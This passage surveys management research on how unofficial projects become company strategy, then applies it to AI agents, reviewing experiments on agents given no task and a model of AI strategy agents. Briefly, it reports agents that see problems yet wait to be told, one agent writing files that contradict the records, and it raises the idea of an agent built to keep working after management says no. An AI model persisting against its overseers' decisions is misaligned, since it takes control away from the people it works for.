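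Forcing also hurts the venture itself, because a team that spends all its time selling one product isn't developing the next one. Burgelman points to Exxon Enterprises, the oil company's venturing arm, which had trouble developing new products in the entrepreneurial firms it had bought.

### Building a business and arguing for it

A single product, even a successful one, rarely gives a large company a reason to change its strategy. The manager above the venture manager therefore tries to build a wider business around it by adding related products, taking over projects from elsewhere in the firm or buying small companies. Burgelman calls this strategic building. At Gamma this was the job of Dr. Franz Korbin, the business development manager responsible for several ventures. When the 1977 case opens, Burns has just taken over the division and has asked Korbin to recommend what to do with the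 medical venture and how to deal with Sherwood.

Burns had good reason to ask about both, because a person who is good at forcing growth may be bad at managing the result. *Medical Equipment (C)* (Burgelman, 1985) describes the venture at a mature stage, when its managers had to position it in several product markets and develop its organization. Selling one machine to as many customers as possible does little to prepare a manager for that work.

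Somebody also has to define the field of business the company would be entering, which Burgelman calls delineating. The pharmacy project's field could be defined as "temperature monitoring for hospitals" or "monitoring for anything that must stay cold". With the second definition, top management would be agreeing to more, because it also covers blood banks, delivery vans and vaccine warehouses. A field defined too narrowly looks unimportant, and one defined too widely will include business that another division already claims.

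A middle manager then has to persuade top management, which Burgelman calls organizational championing. He keeps executives informed, connects the venture to problems they already worry about, and stakes some of his own reputation on it. He has to do this while the evidence is still incomplete, since a clearly safe venture does not need a champion. Burns's complaint to Sherwood suggests that championing was lagging at Gamma. The venture had $37 million in sales, but the rest of the corporation was still unsure how to view it.

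### Ratification

If the argument succeeds, top management ratifies the venture by restating the official strategy to include it, which Burgelman calls retroactive rationalizing. Managers of later projects in the same field can then ask for money under an existing heading without having to explain why the company is in that business.

Top management has options besides adopting a venture whole or closing it. Burgelman suggests asking how important the venture is to the company's strategy and how closely its operations relate to what the company already does. A venture that is important and closely related can go into an existing division, while one that is neither might do better as an independent company.

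Gamma was less accommodating over the next few years. According to *Medical Equipment (D)* (Burgelman, 1985), it realigned its portfolio and discontinued businesses that proved unrelated to its basic direction or unlikely to earn acceptable profits. Rapid sales growth would not have saved the medical venture, or any other, if it had failed either test.

### Why results come before approval

If the refrigeration engineer had asked for permission to enter the hospital market before installing anything, her managers would have seen that the proposal did not fit the plan, and they would have had only her forecast to weigh against it. Two years later she can show them forty pharmacies that pay every month. The plan still doesn't mention hospitals, but managers who want to keep it that way now have to explain why those customers don't justify changing it.

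Acting first also gives senior managers something to learn from. *Strategy Making as a Social Learning Process* (Burgelman, 1988) compared interviews and observations with written documents for three ventures, and concluded that action and understanding develop together. Senior managers benefited from efforts to interpret what people below them had already done. For example, Korbin would have had difficulty writing a strategy for medical equipment before anyone at Gamma had sold some.

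But the people seeking approval also produce the results, so they will produce the kind that wins it. If executives respond to sales, a venture manager may cut prices or promise a level of service the company can't afford. Executives need to ask what the growth cost, because if they look only at the growth curve, they will ratify a business that loses money on each customer.

This way of working also requires that the sums be small. Mollona (2017), in *How visible is the visible hand of top management in strategic renewals?*, quotes Burgelman on the point at which the investment becomes "too large to do the development under the table". An engineer can lend out some sensors without approval but can't build a factory that way. Ventures that need a factory early must get approval on weaker evidence, so this route favors businesses that can start small.

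Some experiments also put other people at risk. If a sensor fails and a pharmacy loses its vaccines, the hospital will blame the company, whose managers never agreed to enter that business. The engineer's results look inexpensive partly because other people bore the risk.

### Presenting a project as if it already fit

Mirabeau's telecommunications study adds detail to what supporters do. Mirabeau and Maguire describe four steps:

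1. People define a project that lies outside the strategy.
2. They mobilize wider support, which gives the project momentum.
3. They present it as consonant with the existing strategy.
4. They embed it in the organization's units, routines and objectives.

The third step relies on what Mirabeau and Maguire call practices of strategy articulation, the ways people put the strategy into words and relate a project to it. Most official strategies are general enough to allow this. The refrigeration company's plan commits it to supermarkets, but it probably also mentions reliable cooling. The engineer's manager can tell the board that hospital monitoring extends the company's reputation for reliability. He isn't lying, but he cites only the part of the plan that helps him and omits the commitment to supermarkets.

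In Burgelman's account, top management changes the strategy to fit the project, whereas in Mirabeau and Maguire's, supporters change the description of the project to fit the strategy. Both can happen to the same project. Executives who amend the strategy know they are changing it, but if they accept that hospital monitoring was always part of "reliable cooling", they may take the company into a new market without noticing that they have decided anything. Researchers therefore have another reason to check a project against the plan in force when it began, since its supporters had an incentive to blur the difference between the two.

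Embedding matters because it makes the project continue by default. While the project depends on one enthusiast, it ends when she leaves or gets bored. Once it has a team with its own manager, a step in the monthly service routine and a line in the annual targets, it continues until somebody decides to stop it, and that person will have to argue with the team's manager.

Mirabeau also distinguishes supporters who begin by promoting a project from those who begin by carrying it out, and new ideas from ideas recycled from earlier projects. Combining these two distinctions gives four paths to emergent strategy. Acting first is common, but some people get backing by promoting the project first. Mirabeau studied only seven projects, so at least one path rests on no more than one case, and the paths are best treated as possibilities.

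### Why some initiatives stay ephemeral

An initiative stays ephemeral if it breaks down somewhere in this sequence. Mirabeau and colleagues describe this in evolutionary terms. A project may fail at selection, when managers at the various levels don't give it resources, or at retention, when it gets resources but nobody changes the strategy or structure to sustain it.

Failures of retention are easier to overlook. A regional manager might pay for the pharmacy installations out of her own budget for a year and then be promoted. If the plan doesn't mention hospitals, no unit owns the service, and nobody's bonus depends on it, her successor could see an unexplained cost and cut it. The service would then end even though no one had judged it a bad idea and the pharmacies may have been delighted with it.

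A mediocre project with a skillful champion can get its own unit and targets and then last for years.

Timing also affects a venture's chances. According to MIT Sloan's *managing internal corporate venturing cycles*, top management tends to see ventures as largely irrelevant when the main business seems to have adequate prospects and there is little uncommitted money. Burgelman, in IBSCDC's *Robert A Burgelman on Corporate Entrepreneurship*, calls the resulting pattern "now we do it; now we don't". Norman Fast, whose study Burgelman cites, found that many new venture divisions were short-lived, and that others changed drastically as corporate strategy or their political position shifted. Management may change its mind more than once about a venture that needs eight years to become profitable.

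### What top management contributes

Top managers also act before proposals reach them. *Managing Growth Through Corporate Venturing* gives senior leaders the task of setting a "ballpark", a general statement of which kinds of venture are desirable, so that people don't spend years on something the company will never want. Top managers then do part of the delineating at the start, so a project inside the ballpark is already close to being induced.

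Firms can also place unofficial projects in a separate venture division. *Managing the new venture division* (Burgelman, 1985) calls such divisions a "design for ambiguity" and reports that firms had used them with mixed success. A division can house a project before anyone has decided whether it belongs in the strategy, but top management still has to create a process for making that decision. Otherwise, ventures wait in the division. *Strategy-Making and Organizational Evolution* (Burgelman, Snihur and Thomas, 2023) accordingly makes the chief executive responsible for updating the firm's internal selection environment, the conditions under which initiatives compete for resources.

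How top management should balance the two kinds of initiative is harder to study, because nobody can rerun a company's history with a different chief executive. Mollona built a computer simulation instead. The simulated firm has a large core business and one small new business outside its strategy. A financial rule assigns all investment to whichever of the two earns the higher return on assets, but the firm's actual spending follows the rule only gradually:

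dA/dt = (a − A)/τ

A is the share of investment that goes to the core business, a is the share the rule sets, and τ measures how slowly the firm adjusts. The value of a is 1 while the core earns more than the new business and drops to 0 once the new business earns more. If τ were four years, the core's actual share would then fall from 100 percent to about 78 percent after one year and 47 percent after three, even though a would be 0 the whole time.

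While the new business earns less than the core, it depends on slack, the uncommitted funds the firm has set aside from its earnings. Mollona concludes that the amount of slack matters less than how top management spreads it over time. Getting the timing right depends on how quickly top managers revise their expectations for the core business and how quickly they then act.

This is a plausible account of why some firms fund new businesses too late. But a simulation with only one new business can't show how executives should pick among twenty, and picking is a large part of strategic context determination.

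### Let chaos reign, then rein in chaos

Burgelman and Grove, Intel's former chief executive, propose in *Let Chaos Reign, Then Rein in Chaos* (2007) that a company's long-term survival depends on repeating a cycle. Leaders loosen control so that people can experiment, then tighten it to align the company behind a direction, and later loosen it again.

The right balance depends on who is changing the rules of the industry. The summary in Managing Research Library's *strategic dynamics* distinguishes four situations:

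| Who is changing the rules | What induced initiatives are for | What autonomous initiatives are for |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Exploiting the core business | Exploring possible growth |
| Others, but not the company | Retreating from the core business in good order | Developing new opportunities before the threat arrives (the priority) |
| The company, but not others | Turning the whole organization in the new direction (the priority) | Continuing to explore |
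| Both | Aligning everyone behind a large bet, or holding the company together until it makes one | Reducing uncertainty before the bet, or experimenting while waiting |

Autonomous initiatives have a purpose in every row, so the advice is to change the emphasis but never stop experimenting. *Let Chaos Reign*, a book chapter on Grove reposted by Westside Toastmasters, explains that a company in trouble can't suddenly start experimenting if it hasn't been doing so all along.

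It is hard to know which row applies. Intel's own managers could easily have picked the wrong one during the 1983 boom, and executives who could reliably recognize their situation would need the framework less. The advice is a reasonable summary of what Burgelman thought he had learned from field research and Grove from his own experience. Both were well informed, but their evidence draws heavily on Intel.

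### Does ratification decide anything?

Burgelman's phrase "retroactive rationalizing" is open to the objection that official adoption may not be a real decision, since to rationalize something is to find respectable reasons for it afterwards. By the time top management adopts a venture, the venture has customers, staff and revenue, and the old business may already be shrinking. Executives may then only be announcing a change that has already happened. This is arguably what happened at Intel, which officially gave up memory years after most of its revenue had come to depend on other products.

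Top managers also reject initiatives. In the 2007 interview, Burgelman treats stopping initiatives and embracing them as equal parts of the same challenge. He describes strategic context determination as settling a venture's place "one way or the other". Mollona notes that top managers can forbid the acquisitions a new business needs to grow, and cites Burgelman's view that ventures fail without strong support from the top.

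Top management's refusals can reflect its own judgment as well as market results. Gamma discontinued some businesses because their prospects for profit were poor, and a skeptic could say that in those cases executives were only confirming market results. But Gamma also dropped businesses because they were unrelated to its basic direction, which can't be determined from sales figures. Executives have to decide what the basic direction is, and a different group of executives might have defined it to include the businesses Gamma dropped.

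Strategy can also change when an expected event never happens. Lamberg, Vaara and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Histories and Strategy Emergence*, studied two such episodes at Nokia. In the mid-1970s the Finnish government planned a state-owned electronics conglomerate. Nokia's managers resisted the plan, which was never carried out, and while they were resisting it Nokia turned toward electronics, which had been peripheral to its strategy. In the late 1980s Nokia tried and failed to set up a joint venture in automotive electronics with Volvo, but the attempt led to research projects whose results later became important to the company.

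In both episodes, top managers acted on what they expected, so it is hard to argue that what had already happened left them no choice. The episodes don't support Burgelman's sequence either, because the impulse came from a government plan and from Nokia's own top management, rather than from a venture lower in the company that was waiting for approval. Lamberg and his coauthors chose the episodes for their large consequences, so they can't be used to estimate how often abandoned plans redirect a company.

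The objection is most convincing when a venture has grown so large that refusing it would be ruinous. It is much weaker for small ventures, which a manager can refuse without much harm and often does by leaving them out of next year's budget. Executives who want a real choice therefore have to look at initiatives early, when the evidence is poor, because by the time the evidence is good the venture may be too big to refuse.

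## Why do employees start such initiatives, and do AI agents share their reasons?

Top management can ratify a project only if somebody has started it, and starting one is risky. If a hospital had lost its vaccines because of the refrigeration engineer's spare sensors, she could easily have lost her job. Management research and economics suggest six reasons why people take such risks:

- They know something top management doesn't. The engineer has watched a pharmacist check the fridges by hand, and nobody at headquarters has.
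- They have skills that the current strategy doesn't use.
- They have some time or money to spare.
- They expect the project to help their career or reputation.
- They are attached to an idea and enjoy working on it.
- They think the official strategy is wrong.

Employees need knowledge, skills and spare resources to start an initiative, and they are motivated to start one by ambition, attachment or disagreement. Most employees have some of both the means and the motives. An AI agent could have all the means to start a project but no motive.

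### Projects that employees hide from management

Bootlegging is work that an employee does on an idea without management's authorization, and often without its knowledge, in the hope of benefiting the company. Criscuolo and ter Wal give the Post-it note as an example. In 1968 a 3M employee discovered the wrong kind of glue and the company abandoned the project, but he kept working on the glue until a colleague helped him find a use for it six years later. 3M lets researchers spend 15 percent of their time on their own projects, so the company may have allowed some of this work.

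A bootlegged project can be induced rather than autonomous. An engineer who secretly improves the company's best-selling cabinet is bootlegging, but her project is induced because it fits the official strategy.

Secret projects are hard to study. Masoudnia (2012) complained in a doctoral thesis that most research rested on one or a few cases, and that authors did not agree on why people bootleg. Criscuolo, Salter and Ter Wal (2014), in *Going Underground*, surveyed employees whether or not they bootlegged, so their evidence is not limited to projects that people later told stories about. They studied a large multinational they call Neptune, where researchers must declare which official projects they spend their time on and managers audit the declarations. They interviewed 25 senior scientists and engineers and 10 research managers, then sent an anonymous survey to all 600 senior technical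 staff in 2010. Of the 408 who replied, 238 gave answers complete enough to analyze.

The interviews are the best evidence on motives. Several people were enthusiastic about an idea and wanted to play with it. Others expected a refusal, and one said that asking management about something new was a mistake "because they all say no". A senior engineer recalled managers telling him and a colleague that consumers would hate their product. The two made it by hand, gave it to ten people, and went back to the managers to report that nine had liked it. He was attached to the idea, but he also thought his managers were wrong and sought evidence they couldn't easily dismiss.

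Criscuolo and colleagues measured results using Neptune's annual innovation rating, in which a committee of managers judges each person's contribution to new products and processes. About a quarter of the sample had the top rating. On average, people recalled spending 14 percent of their time on unofficial projects in 2007. Someone who had spent 23 percent, one standard deviation more, was 17 percent more likely to get the top rating in 2010. A second measure of unofficial work, based on agreement with statements about it and about pet projects, gave a difference of 6 percent.

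Successful people may get more freedom to bootleg. Criscuolo and colleagues tested this and found that bootlegging in 2007 predicted ratings in 2010, while ratings in 2008 and 2009 did not predict bootlegging in 2010. This makes the explanation less likely, but respondents had to remember how they had spent their time three years earlier, and people with top ratings may overstate their past bootlegging. Neptune also limits how many people can get the top rating, so one person's top rating can keep a colleague from getting one. The study therefore can't show that bootlegging made Neptune as a whole more innovative.

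Extra bootlegging helped only in units with a strong innovation record or many other bootleggers. Partway through the study, Neptune tightened its evaluation of early-stage ideas. Average time spent on bootlegging fell, and people who increased theirs anyway were less likely to get the top rating. Every unit went through the change, so the study had no comparison group.

Later research broadly agrees but adds other motives. Huang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *Bootlegging and Individual Innovation Performance*, also find that bootlegging improves individual performance overall, and that creative, high-status people benefit from it. de Jong, Mulhuijzen and Schemmann (2025), in *The nature of underground innovation*, question the standard explanation that employees go underground when a company wants innovation but won't pay for it. They add missionary, user and exploratory orientations,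 whose names suggest that employees may also be motivated by a cause, a practical need or curiosity.

### Aghion and Tirole's model of initiative

Neptune's researchers hid their projects because they expected managers to overrule them. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, show mathematically why the prospect of being overruled also affects how hard people look for projects. They distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. A board that approves whatever the chief executive proposes has formal authority but little real authority.

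In the model, a boss and a subordinate can carry out one of several projects or none. At first the projects all look the same. For each of the two people, at least one project would turn out very badly, so someone who knows nothing about the projects would rather do nothing than guess.

The boss learns what every project is worth with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. Each can raise that probability by working harder, but the extra effort is a burden. The boss's favorite project earns her a profit of B. The subordinate's favorite gives him a private benefit of b, which can include perks, new skills or a chance to show what he can do. The boss earns αB from the subordinate's favorite, and the subordinate gets βb from the boss's, where α and β are numbers between 0 and 1 that measure how closely their interests agree.

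If the boss is informed, she picks her own favorite whatever the subordinate suggests. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his favorite and she accepts it, because αB is better than nothing and she has no better idea. She still has formal authority, but he has the real authority. Their expected payoffs are:

boss: EB + (1 − E)eαB − cost of E

subordinate: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − cost of e

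Aghion and Tirole leave the costs general, apart from assuming that each extra bit of effort costs more than the last. For an example, suppose that the subordinate's cost is e²/2 and that b is at most 1. Raising e slightly then brings him (1 − E)b per unit and costs him e per unit, so he stops where the two are equal:

e = (1 − E)b

The subordinate works harder when he cares more about getting his project and when the boss is less likely to have a project of her own. With b = 1, the outcomes are:

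| Chance the boss is informed (E) | Chance the subordinate is informed (e) | Boss's project chosen | Subordinate's project chosen | No project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 70% | 9% | 21% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 20% | 64% | 16% |

When the boss is less well informed, the subordinate's project goes ahead seven times as often. This is partly because the boss overrules the subordinate less, and partly because the subordinate expects this and so searches harder.

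The boss doesn't necessarily gain from this. In the example, she expects 0.7B + 0.09αB when she is well informed and 0.2B + 0.64αB when she is not. The second is larger only if α is above about 0.91, although she also saves the effort of becoming informed. When her interests differ much from her subordinate's, his initiative leads to projects she wouldn't have chosen.

The boss searches harder when more profit is at stake, when she trusts the subordinate's choices less, and when she expects him to find nothing. Close supervision can therefore reinforce itself, because it makes the subordinate search less, which gives the boss more reason to search.

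A boss who wants initiative might promise not to interfere, but subordinates won't believe her if she will have time to look into their projects. She can make the promise credible by taking on more subordinates than she can properly supervise, and in Aghion and Tirole's model the best-run organization is always somewhat overloaded. She can also give a subordinate the formal right to decide. He then never risks being overruled and chooses effort e = (1 − βE)b. With β = 0.5 and E = 0.2, this raises e from 0.8 to 0.9.

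Neptune's experience is roughly what the model predicts. Stricter review of early ideas made managers more likely to step in, and people spent less time on their own projects. The model doesn't allow for employees hiding a project to avoid the boss's judgment until the evidence is good. It also doesn't distinguish projects inside the official strategy (induced) from those outside it (autonomous), since it explains only how hard people look for projects of their own.

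### The same model with an AI agent as the subordinate

An AI agent can read ten thousand customer complaints overnight for very little money, so it seems natural to expect that cheap computing would produce more initiative. To check this, multiply the subordinate's cost by a factor c, so that it becomes ce²/2. His best effort, up to the maximum of 1, is then:

e = (1 − E)b/c

A subordinate who cares a tenth as much about his project, but for whom searching is a tenth as difficult, will put as much effort into searching as before. Easier search can therefore make up for a weak motive. But if b is exactly zero, e is zero for any c, so an agent that gets nothing from having its own project chosen won't look for one, however easy searching is.

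For many current systems, it is reasonable to start by assuming that the agents have no objectives of their own. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) describes software teams in which one agent plans, another writes the code and a third reviews it. These agents have different jobs but exist only to serve the shared task. The paper contrasts them with an agent in a market that would maximize its own profit even against the market's wider goals.

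However, an agent that values the firm's success for its own sake doesn't need a private benefit to search. Let v be how much it values a successful project for the firm. Its search adds v only if it succeeds and the boss hasn't found a good project herself, so its best effort is (1 − E)v/c, the same formula with v in place of b. Aghion and Tirole have a similar case for people, in which pay linked to profit is generous enough that the subordinate always recommends the boss's favorite project over his own. For an AI agent, training or a broad instruction might have the same effect as that pay.

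Such an agent would propose only projects that the boss would have wanted if she had known about them. These projects could still be autonomous in Burgelman's sense. If headquarters doesn't know that hospitals would pay for monitoring, an agent that cares about profit might start the pharmacy service even though the plan is to sell to supermarkets. But it wouldn't start a project just because it liked the idea, which seems to be how a good deal of the bootlegging at Neptune began.

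Cheap computing also helps the boss, who can have a second AI system summarize everything the first one sees. That would raise E and leave less for the first system to discover. Whether AI produces more initiative from below therefore depends partly on whether search costs fall faster for the boss or for her subordinates.

### What agents do when nobody gives them a task

Researchers have begun to test whether current agents have anything like b or v by observing how they behave when given freedom and no task. Most of these agents run on a language model, a system that a developer trains on large amounts of text and then usually trains further to follow instructions.

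In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six language models from four companies three times each. The agents could store notes and send messages to a human operator, and Szeider told them in a prompt that they had no task and could do what they wanted. Each run lasted ten cycles, and the agent started each new cycle from its last message in the previous one.

All 18 runs produced sustained activity. In seven, the agent set up projects and worked through them. In four, it ran experiments on its own behavior, and in the other seven it wrote philosophy about its own nature. One project, by OpenAI's o3, began with how ants lay scent trails and moved on to an algorithm that also uses warning scents. It ended with a program that the agent could not run, though it did find four bugs in it.

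An agent that designs an algorithm nobody asked for has evidently originated something in the everyday sense. But Szeider also told the agents in the prompt that all activity had to come from them and that they must "proactively choose what to explore". Szeider required initiative but let the agents decide what to do, as the refrigeration company does when it tells its staff to look for new uses for sensors.

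Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, saw much less invention. Their agent ran on Qwen3-4B, a small language model, and had instructions to set itself a task whenever the user didn't provide one. It wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs for recognizing perfect squares, all common exercises in such models' training data. It explored its surroundings only if the prompt encouraged it to, and it repeated tasks that it had failed to record as done. Nachkov and colleagues suspect that the model had no training in coming up with tasks, and they think such training could work.

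Ordinary training may even make agents less curious. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) placed agents in three simulated environments without a task and measured what share of the important places, objects and situations each found within 100 steps. Qwen3-4B found 28.5 percent on average. After further training to complete assigned tasks, it found 18.8 percent.

In *Read and Ignore*, the most relevant experiment, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) built the files of four public-service teams, including a hospital planning its ward staffing and a city running a participatory budget. The files contained problems that an attentive employee might notice, such as overdue reviews, missing data and groups getting less than their share. Ten language models worked in these files under open prompts such as "Do what you want."

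The agents read the records in 96.9 percent of the 1,800 open-ended runs, but produced a document or set themselves a task in only 18.7 percent. In 80.3 percent they wrote nothing and continued until they ran out of turns or time. When Kozachek and Srivastava gave them an explicit task, 86 percent of runs produced something, although the agents read the records in only half of those runs.

The agents usually noticed the problems. Nine of the models later received a vaguer version of an ordinary office request, which was to look at the files and see what needed doing. They mentioned at least one of the problems in 59 percent of runs and worked on one in 3.1 percent. In about a third of runs, the agent wrote that it needed an instruction. Most managers would think an employee lacked motivation if the employee understood a problem, had the time and permission to fix it, and still waited to be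 told.

This finding may not generalize, because most of the ten models were small or old, and nothing in the files changed during a run, so no customer complained and no deadline moved. Given the same office request, a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, worked on one of the problems in 87 percent of runs, although in 35 percent it wrote a file that contradicted the records. Language models can therefore show this kind of initiative, but Kozachek and Srivastava deliberately put every problem within the team's authority, so even the most active agent was probably doing induced work.

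Agents that run for months show a similar pattern. *OpenLife* (2026) followed a community of agents whose default prompt told them they had no independent goals and should stay silent when idle. They mostly reacted to messages and seldom began anything themselves. Later changes to the system made them more active, but the activity was not self-sustaining. *OpenLife* attributes this partly to inadequate machinery for long projects and partly to agents having almost no way to earn money. Because the study was observational and the system kept changing, it can't separate the effect of the prompt from the effects of other factors.

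None of these studies observed an agent departing from an official strategy, and most of them had no official strategy to depart from. They do show that how an agent uses its freedom depends heavily on the model, the prompt and the training, and that seeing an opportunity doesn't reliably lead an agent to act on it.

### Which human reasons carry over

Of the reasons employees start such initiatives, local knowledge is the one AI agents share most fully. An agent that answers customer messages and orders stock sees details that top management doesn't, and it can search them more thoroughly than a person. But an agent keeps its knowledge only if somebody gives it a working memory, and Kozachek and Srivastava's results suggest that it may not act on what it knows.

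AI agents nearly always have skills their jobs don't need, but those skills probably don't motivate them to start initiatives. A language model that orders stock, for example, can also write advertising copy and draft a contract. A chemist stuck in a routine job may start a project out of boredom and worry about falling behind, but there is little evidence that unused skills have the same effect on an agent. Competitors can also rent the same language model, so an initiative built only on its general skills is unlikely to give a firm much of an advantage.

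An agent has less access to spare time than an employee because it usually runs only when a person or program starts it. A researcher at Neptune could take an hour from her official project without asking, but an agent has an idle hour only if its operator pays for one. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes a system in which the agent chooses its own jobs once the user has been away for more than 30 minutes. It picks them from built-in routines for inspection and self-improvement, and its rules exclude payments and publication. This is closer to a free-time program such as Google's, which lets staff spend 20 percent of their time on personal projects, than to bootlegging.

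Career and reputation motives don't carry over directly to AI agents. Nobody promotes an agent or pays it a bonus, and in Szeider's 18 runs no agent asked for greater capabilities or tried to keep running after its session ended. The underlying language model does have something a little like a career, because developers reinforce behavior that users rate well or that scores well on tests. If developers rewarded agents for profitable new ventures, later versions might well look for them. Rewarding the completion of assigned tasks would instead produce agents more like those in *Look Before You Leap*.

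Attachment to an idea is a more doubtful motive for agents. The o3 agent kept working on its ant project for ten cycles, so an agent can persist with a project it chose. But its persistence depended on notes and on a system that kept restarting it, and Nachkov and colleagues' agent lost track of its work whenever it didn't take notes. At Neptune, the interesting cases were people who continued after management had said no. An agent could be built to do that, but few companies would want one.

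An AI agent can disagree with a strategy in the sense that a language model can write a good criticism of a business plan. In the public-service experiment, though, agents often identified what was wrong and did nothing about it. Whether an agent should act on its disagreement depends on the limits its developers and operators set, and many of them train agents to raise the matter with a person instead.

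An agent is likely to have the means to start an initiative, but whether it has a motive depends largely on the people who train and instruct it. A firm can hire an engineer for her knowledge of refrigeration and find that she also brings ambition and a stubborn interest in vaccine fridges. A firm that wants similar motives in an agent will probably have to ask for them or choose a model that acquired them in training. Even then, the agent's goals may differ from a person's. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) compared the goals that models and people chose for themselves and found that they differed.

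### Many copies of one model

In Burgelman's account, autonomous initiatives matter because they supply the variation from which managers select. A thousand employees vary a great deal because they have different training, friends, grudges and hobbies. If a firm replaces them with a thousand agents, the agents may all be copies of the same language model, which could leave managers with less variation to select from.

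Suppose that each of 100 employees independently has a 1 percent chance of thinking of hospitals as a market. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. If 100 copies of a model with the same information always reacted in the same way, the chance would stay at 1 percent. For real copies, the chance would fall somewhere in between, because their outputs usually involve some randomness and they would be dealing with different customers.

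The experiments suggest the effect is real. In Szeider's study, all six runs of GPT-5 and o3 built projects, and all three runs of Claude Opus 4.1 turned to philosophy. Only Grok 4 produced all three kinds of behavior. Szeider ran most of the models at settings that allow very little randomness, which could account for some of this. But Kozachek and Srivastava allowed considerably more randomness, and runs of the same model still tended to resemble each other. In their study, the share of runs that produced anything ranged from zero for one model to 90 percent for another, and the model made more difference than the prompt.

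Copies can diverge over time. *OpenLife* measured how easily one agent's self-directed writing could be told from another's. The differences grew from almost nothing in early April to a peak in mid-May, then settled well above their starting level. But the agents still sounded alike when chatting with each other. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment in which initially identical agents took on different roles. Both results suggest that separate memories and experiences can produce some of the variety that different upbringings give people, though a distinctive voice or role is not the same as a distinctive business idea.

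A firm can add more variety by using models from several developers and giving its agents different information and instructions. Reproducing the variety of employees' motives would be harder. If one prompt tells every agent to look for profitable ideas, they will probably pass over the same ideas that look unprofitable, including the kind an engineer at Neptune would have worked on for a year because he liked it.

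## Can an AI system find a strategy outside the options it was given?

An AI agent could have the knowledge, spare time and even the motive to start the pharmacy service and still not do so, because serving hospitals was not among the options it could consider. Neshenko and Ryall (2026) model this problem mathematically in *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*. They suppose that every firm in a market lets its own AI agent choose its strategy. In their model, the agents learn to forecast very accurately, settle on a few strategies and almost stop trying new ones, possibly long before they have tried the best one.

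Neshenko and Ryall know of no firm that delegates its whole strategy to AI, but some firms delegate parts of it. *AI is the Strategy* (Bohnsack and de Wet, 2025) describes Swan AI, an Israeli startup whose three founders aim for $30 million in annual recurring revenue without hiring anyone else. Swan AI sells an agent that finds sales leads. The client describes the customers it wants, and the agent looks for matching companies, writes to them and adjusts its messages based on the replies.

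### How the agents in the model choose

Each agent has what Neshenko and Ryall call an awareness frame, which has three parts:

- a catalog of business models the agent could recommend
- a list of outcomes it can record, such as profit or market share
- a set of forecasting rules, each with a probability of being the right one

The catalog may hold trillions of entries, because it includes every business model the AI could assemble from the parts it knows. If a retailer's agent knows about cheap shops and high-quality shops, its catalog includes a shop with good quality and low prices from the start, even if nobody has ever opened one.

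In each period, the agent forecasts each business model's payoff over a fixed number of future periods and recommends the best one. The number is finite because the agent can't store unlimited forecasts. The firm carries out the recommendation, the agent records what happened, and the forecasting rules that predicted it well gain probability.

The agent sees results only for the business model the firm used. Similarly, Swan AI's agent learns which messages work on the companies it writes to, but nothing about the kinds of company that the client's description left out.

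Neshenko and Ryall prove that, with probability 1, agents like these reach a self-confirming equilibrium in finite time. In that state, each agent makes the best choice according to its own forecasts, and events keep matching those forecasts to within a small margin. But the forecasts only have to be right about the strategies in use. An agent can be badly wrong about a strategy it never tries, because nothing happens that would correct it.

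Firms run by people have this problem too. Burgelman had heard that Intel's finance staff misjudged the return on making the iPhone's processor. If they did, they could not have learned of the mistake from Intel's own sales, because Intel did not make the processor.

### A strategy the agent knows about but never tries

Suppose strategy A pays 10 in every period. Strategy B pays either 15 or 6 in every period, and a single trial would show which. The agent assigns probability p to 15 and values money received one period later at 0.9 times its value today.

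A trial of B pays 15p + 6(1 − p) on average, which is 6 + 9p, so it costs 4 − 9p compared with staying with A. If B turns out to pay 15, the firm switches and gains 5 in every later period. Those gains are worth 5 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …) = 45 today. If B pays 6, the firm goes back to A. The agent should therefore try B only if

45p > 4 − 9p

which means p must exceed 4/54, or about 0.074.

An agent that starts with p = 0.05 stays with A, because trying B would cost 3.55 for an expected gain of 2.25. It therefore learns nothing about B, and p is still 0.05 ten years later. If B would have paid 15, the firm gives up 5 in every period, a loss worth 50 today. The agent's forecast for A is perfect, so anyone who checked it against the accounts would conclude that the agent was doing an excellent job.

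The example has no limit on how far ahead the agent looks. With a limit, the agent needs more confidence in B before it will try it:

| Periods the agent looks ahead | Smallest p at which it tries B |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.11 |
| No limit | 0.07 |

A manager who suspects this problem can refund 4 for any trial, and the agent will then try B at any p above zero. She could also tell it to try something untested now and then. She can't do this for everything in a catalog of trillions, though, and the agent's caution is costly only where its probabilities are wrong. If a thousand untested strategies each really had a 1 percent chance of paying 15, each trial would cost 3.91 on average and bring back 0.45.

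In the example from Neshenko and Ryall's paper, two identical firms choose how much to produce. The price is 100 minus their combined output, and each unit costs 10 to make. The agents can choose an output of 22.5, 30 or 45, which they initially expect to earn profits of 837, 778 and 534, respectively. Both choose 22.5, so the price is usually 55 and each earns about 1,013, ignoring noise in the prices. Their forecast for 22.5 improves every period, but their forecasts for 30 and 45 never change.

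Both agents are wrong about 30. A firm that moved to 30 alone would earn 1,125. If both moved, the price would fall to 40 and each would earn 900, so here the mistake helps the firms and hurts their customers. Neither agent has agreed to anything or threatened the other. Neshenko and Ryall picked the starting forecasts to produce this outcome, and different forecasts could have led the firms to settle on 30.

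The proof assumes that the market always responds to the firms' choices in the same way, and that each agent's forecasting rules include a correct one. If customers' tastes kept shifting, even the forecasts for the current strategy would keep failing, and the agents would probably have more reason to look at alternatives.

### A strategy that is missing from the frame

Suppose there is also a strategy C, which pays 30 but is not in the agent's catalog. The agent has no estimate of the probability that C pays, so there is no p to compare with 0.074. Refunding trials, lengthening the horizon or telling the agent to experiment won't help, because it would pick its experiments from the same catalog.

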